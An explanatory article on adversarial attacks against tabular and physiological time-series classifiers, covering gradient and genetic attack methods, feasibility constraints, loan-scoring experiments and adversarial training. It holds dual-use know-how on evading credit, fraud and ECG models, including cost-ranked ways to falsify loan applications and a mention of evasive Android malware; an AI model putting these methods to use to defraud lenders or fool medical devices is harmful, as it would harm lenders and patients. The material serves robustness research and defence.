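# Adversarial attacks on tabular and physiological time-series classifiers: how inputs are perturbed and what makes a perturbation realistic

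## What an adversarial example is when the input is not an image

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, using parameters fitted to examples with known answers. Banks use classifiers to decide on loan applications, network operators to detect malicious traffic, and makers of medical devices to recognise irregular heart rhythms. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a classifier give the wrong answer, even though the correct answer has not changed. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where changes too faint to see can make a classifier confidently misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Models that work on tables and physiological signals have the same weakness, but an attacker has less freedom there because a small change to a loan record can produce a loan that no bank could issue, while almost any small change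 to an image still leaves a valid image.

### Tables and signals as inputs

A tabular model takes a feature vector, the row of numbers and categories that describes one case. Entries can be continuous (an interest rate), integer (a number of open accounts) or categorical (a card brand). Most models compute only with numbers, so engineers usually turn each categorical entry into a "one-hot" block, which has one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. These blocks can make up most of a table. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, the census dataset Adult has 105 columns after this step, 99 of them categorical.

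A time series is an ordered list of measurements. For example, an electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage at short, regular intervals, and a recording with several leads (electrical views of the heart) forms a grid of leads by time. Its values share one unit, as pixel values do, but they cannot vary independently, because the heart's voltage is continuous and every lead measures the same heart.

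The usual mathematical definition covers both. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review, give it as follows. For a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a changed input x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and L0 is the number of features changed. Raising three features by 0.1 each gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L∞, about 0.17 in L2, and 3 in L0. The formula does not require y to still be the correct label for x′. It uses the budget in place of that requirement, on the assumption that a small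 enough change cannot alter the true label.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's scores or final labels, or develops the attack on a substitute model in the hope that the same inputs will mislead the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the parameters. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

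The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly. The two add up to 100% only if they are measured on the same inputs. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly, and an attacker who perturbs only those 90 causes the model to misclassify 45. The attack success rate is 50%, but robust accuracy over all 100 cases is 45% if the other ten stay wrong. Some authors use "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks.

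### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. In most white-box attacks, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives how fast the loss changes as each feature increases.

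Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient, then adds ε to each feature whose gradient entry is positive and subtracts ε from each feature whose entry is negative. Every feature with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, the most an L∞ budget allows.

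Suppose a model with three features approves a loan when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is above zero. An applicant who should get the loan has the values (1, 1.9, 0.2), so the score is 2 − 1.9 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the model approves. Because approval is correct, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the features are opposite to those of the weights. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the values to (0.9, 2.0, 0.1). The score becomes 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.05 = −0.15, and the model rejects the applicant. The score has fallen by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest change possible within the same L∞ budget.

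Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a linear model. If every feature changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This increase grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. With 1,000 features and weights of average size 1, steps of 0.1 move the score by 100. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for roughly the same arithmetic to apply.

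Random errors do much less harm. Three errors of size 0.1 can have eight combinations of sign, only two of which push the applicant's score below zero, and the average shift is zero. A sensor fault is an unintended wrong reading, such as drift or a stuck value. Like random noise, it isn't chosen to change the classifier's output, but its errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

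xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The attacker starts at x or at a random permitted point near it. In each round, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point and moves each feature by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping every value to between x − ε and x + ε. In the loan example with α = 0.04, the third round would move each feature 0.12 from its starting value, so the projection reduces the distance to 0.1. PGD and FGSM reach the same point in this example because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so recomputing it usually lets PGD find a higher loss than FGSM.

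Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by running it on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, and it supports the conjecture less strongly for tables, where many features cannot change in small steps.

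Attacks designed for images also work on time series with little modification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and an iterative version of it to networks trained on 85 public time-series datasets. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the iterative version reduced it by 56.89%. Networks trained on short series were harder to mislead, as would be expected if the effects of small changes add up across time steps.

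### Why a small norm is not enough

The projection in PGD returns the input to a permitted region that someone has to define. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose an L∞ ball because it roughly captures what looks the same to a person, but they called for better notions of similarity for images too. The choice is reasonable for pixels, which all share a scale and a meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.007 in one demonstration, the size of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

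Suppose x₁ in the loan example records whether the applicant has a job, with 1 for employed and 0 for unemployed. The value 0.9 that FGSM produced is then impossible, and rounding it back to 1 gives a score of 0.05, so the model approves the loan. The attacker could instead set x₁ to 0 in the original record, which lowers the score from 0.2 to −1.8. This change is ten times the L∞ budget, but it is the smallest possible change under the L0 norm because it alters only one feature. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the same switch from employed to unemployed to show that norms don't measure whether the correct decision has changed. An applicant without a job is a higher risk, so the model may well be right to refuse the loan.

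A single perturbation budget also works poorly for a table that mixes numerical and categorical columns. Switching a category in a one-hot block changes two columns by 1 each, an L2 distance of about 1.41, while an important change to a numerical column may be far smaller. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) explains that a tight budget therefore nearly rules out changes to categories, while a loose one permits disproportionate changes elsewhere. The measurements in *TabAttackBench* are consistent with this. On datasets made up mostly of categorical columns, some attacks altered between 72% and 99% of the numerical features and at most 1% of the categorical ones. PGD was the exception, but a small signed step leaves fractional values in a one-hot block. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for fraud and credit models, gives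 the example of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

An image attack without such limits can produce far less realistic records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a decision-tree model that sorts network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. They used HopSkipJump, a black-box method from image research that needs only the model's labels. It changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. When the researchers repaired the records afterwards by rounding values in integer columns and leaving one active category in each block, the share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

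Inputs that follow the table's rules can still fool the model. A2PM, a method designed for tables that respects the specified value ranges and category combinations, changed 89.2% of the predictions in the same test. The fall to 42.9% mainly reflects how often HopSkipJump's examples stop fooling the model once they are repaired.

An adversarial example should meet three separate conditions, and for images a small norm roughly secures all of them. *Feasibility* means that the changed input obeys the rules that real inputs obey. *Plausibility* means that it looks normal to an expert or a statistical check. *Semantic preservation* means that its correct label stays the same. A card encoded as half Visa is infeasible. Slightly raising an applicant's income may break no rule and leave their true risk unchanged, but it is implausible if the new income looks suspicious beside the stated occupation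 and expenses. Changing the applicant's employment status to "unemployed" is feasible and plausible, but it can change the correct label.

An FGSM perturbation to a signal takes only two values, +ε and −ε, so it jumps up and down over time like a square wave. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that ordinary PGD leaves similar square-wave artefacts in an ECG. No heart produces these artefacts at any size, so a small perturbation budget does not make them realistic. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, instead applied one fixed, smooth perturbation to many patients' ECGs. In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the model diagnosed a heart attack, because the perturbation imitates the raised segment of the trace that doctors associate with one. The altered trace is plausible by design, but it is harder to say whether "healthy" is still its correct label.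 The patient has not changed, but a cardiologist who saw only the trace might make the same diagnosis as the model.

### The rules that real inputs obey

For tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues divide feasibility into three kinds of constraint:

- Some features cannot change, either by nature, like a date of birth, or because the attacker has no access to them. Attack programs usually mask these features and perturb only the rest.
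- Each feature has a permitted type and range. Age is a whole number between, say, 0 and 120, and a one-hot block contains a single 1.
- Features depend on one another. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt, and a loan's instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term.

Researchers enforce the dependencies by adding a penalty to the attack's objective or by repairing the record, and the timing of the repair strongly affects how many valid adversarial records the attack finds. Zeng and colleagues ran a PGD-type attack on records from the lending platform Lending Club and counted only the records that both changed the model's prediction and satisfied every rule. When they ignored the rules during the attack and filtered the results afterwards, an average of 3.7 records qualified, which would have made a vulnerable model look safe. When they recalculated the instalment after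 every step and froze the fields that a borrower cannot edit, 2,832.3 qualified with the same budget.

The results on online card payments give a reason to separate the rules that make data valid from the limits on what an attacker can change. Restoring valid one-hot blocks during the attack raised the count from 0 to 93.7. Freezing the fields outside the attacker's control then cut it to 4.3, because those fields included many of the columns the model relied on. A model's exposure therefore depends partly on whether the attacker controls its most informative fields.

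Physiological signals have their own constraints. *Smoothness* limits how abruptly neighbouring samples can differ, and the *frequency band* limits how fast the signal can oscillate. Jia and Liao built both limits into their attack by averaging over about 50 milliseconds and confining the perturbation's energy to frequencies below 15 Hz. They also capped the perturbation's amplitude at 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead.

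When a model reads a long recording in overlapping windows, the same moment appears in several inputs. A real sensor records one value for that moment, but an attacker who perturbs each window separately may give it several. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on forecasting models for neglecting this kind of consistency across consecutive samples.

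*Agreement between channels* is a signal's closest equivalent to the instalment formula. In a standard ECG, lead I plus lead III equals lead II under Einthoven's law, and Goldberger's equations give three further leads from these. Adding 0.1 millivolts to lead I alone violates Einthoven's law. However, according to *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026), real recordings satisfy these relations only approximately because of noise and distortion. A check based on them therefore needs some tolerance, so an attacker can make small changes that still pass it.

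### Feature space and problem space

All these constraints apply to the feature space, the numbers that a model reads. Those numbers describe real objects, such as a program, a network connection or a patient, which make up the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the link as a function φ that turns an object z into a feature vector x. Attacks in feature space find a vector x′ that misleads the model. Carrying out the attack requires an object z′ that produces x′, but in general no formula gives z′ from x′. The paper calls this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

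Their own case is malicious software for Android phones. An attacker who inserts code to change one feature brings in whatever else that code contains, and so changes other features too, which the paper calls side-effect features. A search among real programs can therefore follow the gradient only approximately. The paper lists four things that the designer of such an attack must specify:

- which transformations are available;
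- which meaning must survive, so that malware, for example, still does its harm;
- what makes the object plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which ordinary processing steps the change has to withstand.

Despite these difficulties, the researchers produced working evasive programs in a few minutes each in experiments on a dataset of about 170,000 apps.

The distinction also explains part of the employment example. When an applicant loses a job, the change occurs in problem space and then appears in the record, and the correct decision may change with it. Lying about having a job changes only the record, so the correct decision stays the same, even though the two feature vectors can be identical. For a physiological signal, the distinction is between altering the stored file, where an intruder can write any number, and introducing a false signal at the body, electrode or cable, which must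 still pass through the device's amplifier and filters.

### What 53 studies took into account

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in early 2025 and selected 53 studies, which between them introduced 61 attacks on tabular models. All 53 measured how often their attacks succeeded. The other considerations fared less well:

| Consideration | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any feasibility constraint | 44 |
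| Features that cannot change | 33 |
| Permitted types and ranges | 38 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of constraint | 13 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | 6 |
| Transfer to another model | 15 |
| At least one defence | 19 |

Some of these counts include studies that only loosely fit the category. The reviewers counted two studies under plausibility for rounding integers and respecting minimum and maximum values, which is closer to feasibility. Of the studies that dealt with relations between features, 13 did so implicitly, mostly with generative models that imitate the overall distribution of the data. The reviewers cite an evaluation in which up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules. Norms remain the default, and 34 studies use one as an attack objective. The reviewers also excluded attacks that operate before feature extraction, so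 the counts cover work in feature space and omit much of the research on real objects.

The attacks are hard to compare. Only 21 of the 61 have public code, and more than half of the datasets appear in only one study. One study measured success by the money a bank would lose, while the rest mostly counted errors.

The number for semantic preservation is small partly because some researchers don't think an attack has to meet that condition. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), Kireev and colleagues argue that an attack's cost and payoff can matter more than whether anyone would notice it. According to the reviewers, Kireev and colleagues also regard any feasible input that achieves the attacker's aim as a real threat, even if the correct label has changed. That position makes sense for a bank estimating its losses, but it doesn't suit a test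 of whether the model is wrong, because refusing a loan is an error only if the applicant should still have received it.

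## Loan applications: constraints written by experts

A credit-scoring model predicts from a loan application whether the borrower will repay. Applicants supply part of the input and want a particular prediction, so they have a clear motive to attack the model. The data also follow rules that a specialist can write down exactly, such as the formula that links the monthly instalment to the amount borrowed. The first attacks for this setting were designed only to escape a bank employee's attention. Later attacks also had to obey the written rules, while a rival approach limited the attacker's budget instead of the distance between the original and altered applications.

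### Changing the entries that nobody checks

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagined a bank customer who fills in false information because the model would otherwise refuse the loan. The application still has to look credible to an employee who reads it. They assumed the employee concentrates on a few entries, such as income and age, so the attacker should barely change those and make larger changes elsewhere. In their illustration, a careful attacker changes the number of pets instead of the salary, which a naive attacker would change.

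Their method, LowProFool (from "low profile"), gives each feature a weight that represents how likely an expert is to examine it. It then looks for the perturbation r that minimises

g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂.

The first term is small when the model puts the application in the attacker's target class t, here "approve". In the second term, ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by its weight in v, and λ sets how heavily visible changes count. If income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, changing income by 0.1 contributes 0.09, while changing the number of pets by 0.5 contributes only 0.05. In each round, the program takes a small step that lowers g, then clips every feature to its range in the data. At the end, it keeps the least visible of the points that changed the model's decision.

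Ballet and colleagues weighted each feature by the strength of its linear correlation with the correct answer, instead of using weights supplied by an expert. They assumed that an expert's intuition follows the same pattern.

They attacked neural networks trained on four credit datasets. LowProFool succeeded in about 95% of cases on three of them and 86% on the fourth, while FGSM ranged from 0% to 59%. DeepFool, an image attack that looks for a short route across the model's decision boundary, succeeded almost every time. LowProFool's perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's, but they were smaller once weighted, and on one dataset their weighted size was only 60% of DeepFool's. LowProFool minimises the weighted size, so this confirms that the optimisation works, but it doesn't establish that a bank employee would miss the changes. On the Australian Credit dataset, the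 weighted perturbation was four times the average distance between an application and its nearest neighbour, so by that measure an altered application typically resembled its original less than the most similar other application did.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later rated LowProFool the most perceptible of three attacks without a fixed budget, though better overall than FGSM and PGD. One reason is that LowProFool made larger changes to features with a narrow distribution. A modest change stands out in a column where most customers have nearly the same value, and weights based on correlation don't reflect this.

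The more basic problem is that LowProFool checks each column separately. Clipping keeps the loan amount and the instalment within their own ranges, but the instalment may no longer match the loan. The method also treats whole numbers as continuous, and the experiments left out categories with no natural order. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) later tested LowProFool with the relations between features enforced. Across four datasets and five types of model, LowProFool produced valid adversarial versions of only three records. Some of the failures may be due to the test's cap on plain L2 distance, which LowProFool does not try to keep small.

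### A language for rules

To make an attack respect such relations, someone first has to state them in a form that a program can use. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, proposed a short grammar for this purpose:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The first line defines a rule ω. A rule can join two others with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), compare two quantities, or require a feature f to take one of several listed values. The sign ≽ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The second line defines a quantity ψ, which can be a constant c, a feature, an arithmetic combination of two quantities, or xᵢ, the value that feature i had in the original record. Rules can use the original value to limit what an attacker can change. For example, a rule can freeze a feature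 by requiring it to equal its original value, or allow only increases by requiring it to be at least that value.

A rule in this form is either true or false, which gives a search no sense of direction. The framework therefore translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves away from satisfying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A and B | penalty of A plus penalty of B |
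| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is tiny |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| f is one of several values | the distance from f to the nearest of them |

Simonetto and colleagues applied the grammar to loan records from Lending Club. They kept only loans that borrowers had repaid in full or defaulted on, and removed every feature that the lender could not have known at the time of the request, which left 47 input features. They froze 19 features that Lending Club controls, limited every feature to the range seen in the training data, and wrote ten rules that relate features to one another, seven of them non-linear.

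One of these rules gives the monthly instalment I for a loan of amount L at a monthly rate R over T months:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.4308. The fraction comes to 0.033214, and the instalment is 332.14. If an attacker raises the amount to 10,100 and changes nothing else, the formula gives 335.46. The record still contains 332.14, so the penalty is 3.32.

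An attack can remove this penalty by raising the instalment or by cutting the amount back to 10,000, but cutting the amount would undo the change the attacker wanted. A repair step avoids this by computing the right-hand side of the formula from the other features and writing the result, 335.46, into the instalment column. In practice a lender's own software would probably do this. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench* that credit applicants can alter only some of the features a model reads, and that internal processing produces the rest. Repair therefore reproduces the lender's arithmetic and requires nothing extra from the applicant.

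### Gradient steps and genetic search

The 2021 framework turns the penalties into two attacks. The first, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Each step now follows the gradient of this combined quantity, which includes only convex penalties. These are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill on them cannot end in a minimum that isn't the lowest point. The instalment rule multiplies the amount by a function of the rate, which makes its penalty non-convex, so the repair step enforces that rule instead.

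The second attack, the multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack (MOEVA), needs no gradient. It uses the model's predicted probability, along with the list of features and rules, and minimises three numbers at once: the probability that the loan will go unpaid, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty. An attack succeeds when the probability is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is exactly zero. The search runs as follows:

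1. It fills a population with copies of the original application, which satisfies every rule.
2. It picks pairs of parents and swaps stretches of their feature values to make new candidates.
3. It changes some of the new candidates' editable features at random, within the permitted ranges.
4. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, fills any remaining places from the next best and returns to the second step.

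One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. A record with an amount of 10,100 and the old instalment can survive a round despite its penalty if it has the lowest predicted risk so far. A later change may then correct the instalment. The search can therefore reach a valid record through invalid ones, whereas a method that discarded every invalid candidate would stop.

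Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks against a neural network with three hidden layers, using 4,000 loans that had gone unpaid. They also tried ordinary PGD, both alone and followed by a mathematical solver that looked for a nearby record satisfying the rules.

| Attack | Obeyed the rules | Changed the prediction | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
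| CPGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

The solver could make a few records valid, but the model then classified them correctly. CPGD made records valid, or got them misclassified, far more often than it did both. If the two outcomes were independent, about 13.6% of the loans would have had both, so achieving one seems to make the other harder. MOEVA also works on models without gradients, and it succeeded on 41.51% of loans against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

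### A better gradient attack, then both together

MOEVA succeeded but needed a lot of computation, and in 2024 Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy returned to the gradient method to find out why it had done so badly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduces constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which changes CPGD in four ways.

- *Adaptive steps.* CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. CAPGD begins with a step of twice the budget and reviews its progress at checkpoints. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step has stayed the same.
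- *Momentum.* Each move combines the new gradient step, with a weight of 0.75, and the previous move, with a weight of 0.25. This carries the search through places where the gradient briefly points the wrong way.
- *Repair in every round.* The program recalculates each feature that a rule defines from others, such as the instalment, before it computes the next gradient.
- *Two starting points.* One run begins at the original record and another at a random point within the budget, in case the first gets stuck among invalid records.

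With z for the point that an ordinary gradient step would reach, the update is

xᵏ⁺¹ = R(Π(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))),

where Π again projects onto the budget and R is the repair. Because the repair comes last, it can push a record back outside the budget. A final check therefore tests the rules, the model's prediction and the distance together.

The 2024 paper presents repair in every round as an addition, but the 2021 formula for CPGD already includes it. The introduction to the 2021 paper, however, describes repair as processing after the attack. On the Lending Club data, a model called TabNet had 30.4% accuracy under CAPGD without repair in every round and 6.3% with it. Removing this step made almost no difference on phishing addresses and intensive-care records, whose rules are simpler.

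The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA, which takes more computation, only on the records where CAPGD failed.

### What CAA did to the Lending Club models

The researchers allowed an L2 perturbation of up to 0.5 and attacked only loans that a model should reject, meaning those whose borrowers later defaulted. Lending Club had approved all of these loans. If a model approved one before any attack, the researchers left it unchanged and counted it as an error. They counted an attack as failed if the record it produced broke a rule.

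The "clean accuracy" in these results is therefore the share of bad loans that a model catches, which is 69.5% for TabTransformer. For the same kind of model, *TabularBench* reports 63.3% accuracy across good and bad loans, and only about 31% of the loans the model flags are actually bad. These classifiers are weak even before an attack, although the researchers found that they perform about as well as XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

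The five models are neural networks designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other. RLN learns how strongly to limit the size of each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME trains partly on unlabelled records. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each model still caught.

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
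|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

CAA reversed the decision on about 89% of the bad loans that TabTransformer had detected, and on all of those that RLN had detected. Its gradient method, CAPGD, did far better than its genetic search on VIME but far worse on TabTransformer. Running CAPGD first also cut the time for the attack on RLN from 50 seconds to 10.

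CPGD had no effect on any of the five, down from a 9.85% success rate in 2021. The comparison is somewhat unfair because CPGD ran for ten iterations here and 1,000 in its own paper. But CAPGD also ran for ten, so its advantage over CPGD does not come from a longer search.

These figures are upper limits on the models' robustness, since a better attack could lower them. The researchers' tests with other budgets show that CAA misses some solutions. When they raised the permitted distance from 0.5 to 1, TabTransformer's score fell from 7.9% to 2.2%, but at a distance of 5 it rose to 7.1%. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would never do worse with it. STG's score also rose, from 38.5% at a distance of 1 to 48.9% at 5, so its apparent resistance may be partly due to the attack's weakness.

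### Training on attacked loans

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked records with their correct labels so that it learns to resist attacks. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* applied it to the same five designs, using PGD to make the attacked records. *TabularBench* reports the same Lending Club scores and adds the models' accuracy over all loans, good and bad. All values are percentages.

| Model after adversarial training | Bad loans caught | Still caught under CAA | Accuracy over all loans, no attack |
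|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 73.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 |
| RLN | 69.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| VIME | 65.5 | 10.4 | 65.1 |
| STG | 15.6 | 12.1 | 78.8 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.9 |

TabTransformer and RLN became robust with little loss of accuracy, while VIME barely improved. TabTransformer caught 70.3% of bad loans under attack, up from 7.9%, but its accuracy over all loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0% because it refused more good borrowers.

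STG and TabNet collapsed. TabNet began approving every application, and its overall accuracy of 79.9% looks like the best in the table only because about 80% of these borrowers repaid. The collapse is partly due to the model's threshold for rejecting loans. TabNet still ranked a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one 65.6% of the time, down from 72.2% before, so a lower threshold would let it catch some bad loans again. Neither paper tests how robust it would be at that lower threshold.

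A score based on bad loans alone can also make a model look better than it is. A model that refused everyone would catch 100% of bad loans, with or without an attack. One version of TabNet in *TabularBench*, trained with both attacked and synthetic records, refused everyone and was right about only 20.1% of all loans. Reports of robust accuracy on one class should therefore also show how the model treats good applicants.

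*TabularBench* extends the comparison to more than 200 models on five datasets, and its main addition is synthetic training data. The researchers used generators to produce 100 times as many records as each dataset contained. They also tried Cutmix, a much simpler method that makes a new row by combining half the features from each of two rows in the same class. Cutmix gave the best robustness more often than any other method, though not in every case. On Lending Club, STG no longer collapsed when adversarial training was combined with synthetic data. With records from the CTGAN generator, it caught 83.3% of bad loans without an attack, but it classified only half of all applications correctly.

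The 2021 framework paper had tested two other defences against MOEVA. Retraining the neural network on MOEVA's valid examples reduced the attack's success rate from 97.48% to 85.20% in a test where the attacker had four times the distance budget used in training. For the random forest, the same retraining reduced the success rate from 41.51% to 3.90%.

The other defence adds rules. The defender creates a new column from two important features. The column is 1 if exactly one of them is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who moves either feature across its average must keep the new column consistent. This lowered MOEVA's success rate against the neural network to 80.43%, about as much as retraining did. The repair step in CAPGD could fill in such a column directly, so the defence may help only against attacks that have to search for the right value. The 2024 experiments did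 not include this defence.

CPGD and CAPGD add up all the penalties with equal weight, so they can leave a hard-to-satisfy rule broken when that improves the rest of the objective. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead uses augmented Lagrange multipliers, which give each rule its own weight and raise it while the record keeps breaking that rule. Its main attack looks for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that makes the model misclassify many records, and a variant handles single records. The paper reports gains of 2.90% to 47.90% in attack success rate over the strongest earlier method. A universal perturbation would suit someone who sells advice to many applicants, because the buyers would not need access to the model.

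### Counting the attacker's money

All the attacks so far limit how far a record may move. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that this is the wrong limit. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. There is no sensible way to judge the phone switch by distance. A fraudster who can get $2,000 past a detector also has no reason to stop at $201. The fraudster is limited by the cost of each change and the money that a successful attack brings in.

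An attack can be modeled by the cost c of its changes and the gain g if it succeeds, with utility g − c. One kind of attacker has a fixed budget ε, so c cannot exceed ε. Another requires a utility of at least τ, and will therefore spend more to get a large loan than a small one.

Their search treats each possible record as a point and links any two that differ in one feature. It compares all single-feature changes to the current record and makes the one that shifts the model's score most per dollar. A change that lowers the predicted risk by 0.05 for $10 therefore comes before one that lowers it by 0.20 for $100. The method needs only the model's scores. On a payment-fraud dataset, it succeeded more often and at lower cost than a PGD attack modelled on LowProFool's idea of weighting features.

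For loans, they used data on about 300,000 applicants from the lender Home Credit, and assumed that an attacker could change 28 of the 33 features. They estimated the prices themselves:

| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Email address, or the day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Each extra dollar of income | $1 |
| A new phone number | $10 |
| A temporary change to official records, such as car ownership | $100 |
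| A forged document or a lasting change of status, such as a false diploma | $1,000 |
| One round of improving an external credit score | $10,000 |

The last entry represents credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares an account for a fee. In the model, each round halves the gap to a perfect score of 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does moving from 0.75 to 0.875, so equal improvements cost more as the score rises. No norm can represent this, because a norm measures only the size of a change, regardless of the starting score.

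The attacker's gain was defined as the size of the loan. Against undefended models, attackers with fixed budgets made an average profit of between $400,000 and $600,000 per successful attack. Even without attacks, the undefended model was right only 68.0% of the time, and a model that ignored every feature an attacker could change was right 55.6% of the time, not far above chance. Ignoring those features gives complete protection against this attacker, so a defence is worth having only if it keeps accuracy above 55.6%.

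The choice of limit mattered most for defence. Adversarial training against attackers with a fixed budget did little to stop those who sought profit, and with some settings it increased their profit. An alternative is to give each training example a budget equal to its loan amount minus a threshold τ, which concentrates protection on the largest loans. With τ at $1 million, a loan of $1.2 million gets a budget of $200,000 and any loan below $1 million gets none. Even that loose setting reduced the attacks' success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

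The profits depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. They count the whole loan as a gain, which is right only for someone who never intends to repay. A borrower who exaggerates but plans to repay gains only the benefit of having the loan. When the gain is hundreds of thousands of dollars and most changes cost $1,000 or less, almost any successful attack is profitable, so the exact prices have little effect on whether an attack is worth attempting. Kireev and colleagues say their main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aims, prices and budget. They note that a lower bound on the prices is enough, because a model that withstands attacks at those prices also withstands them at higher ones.

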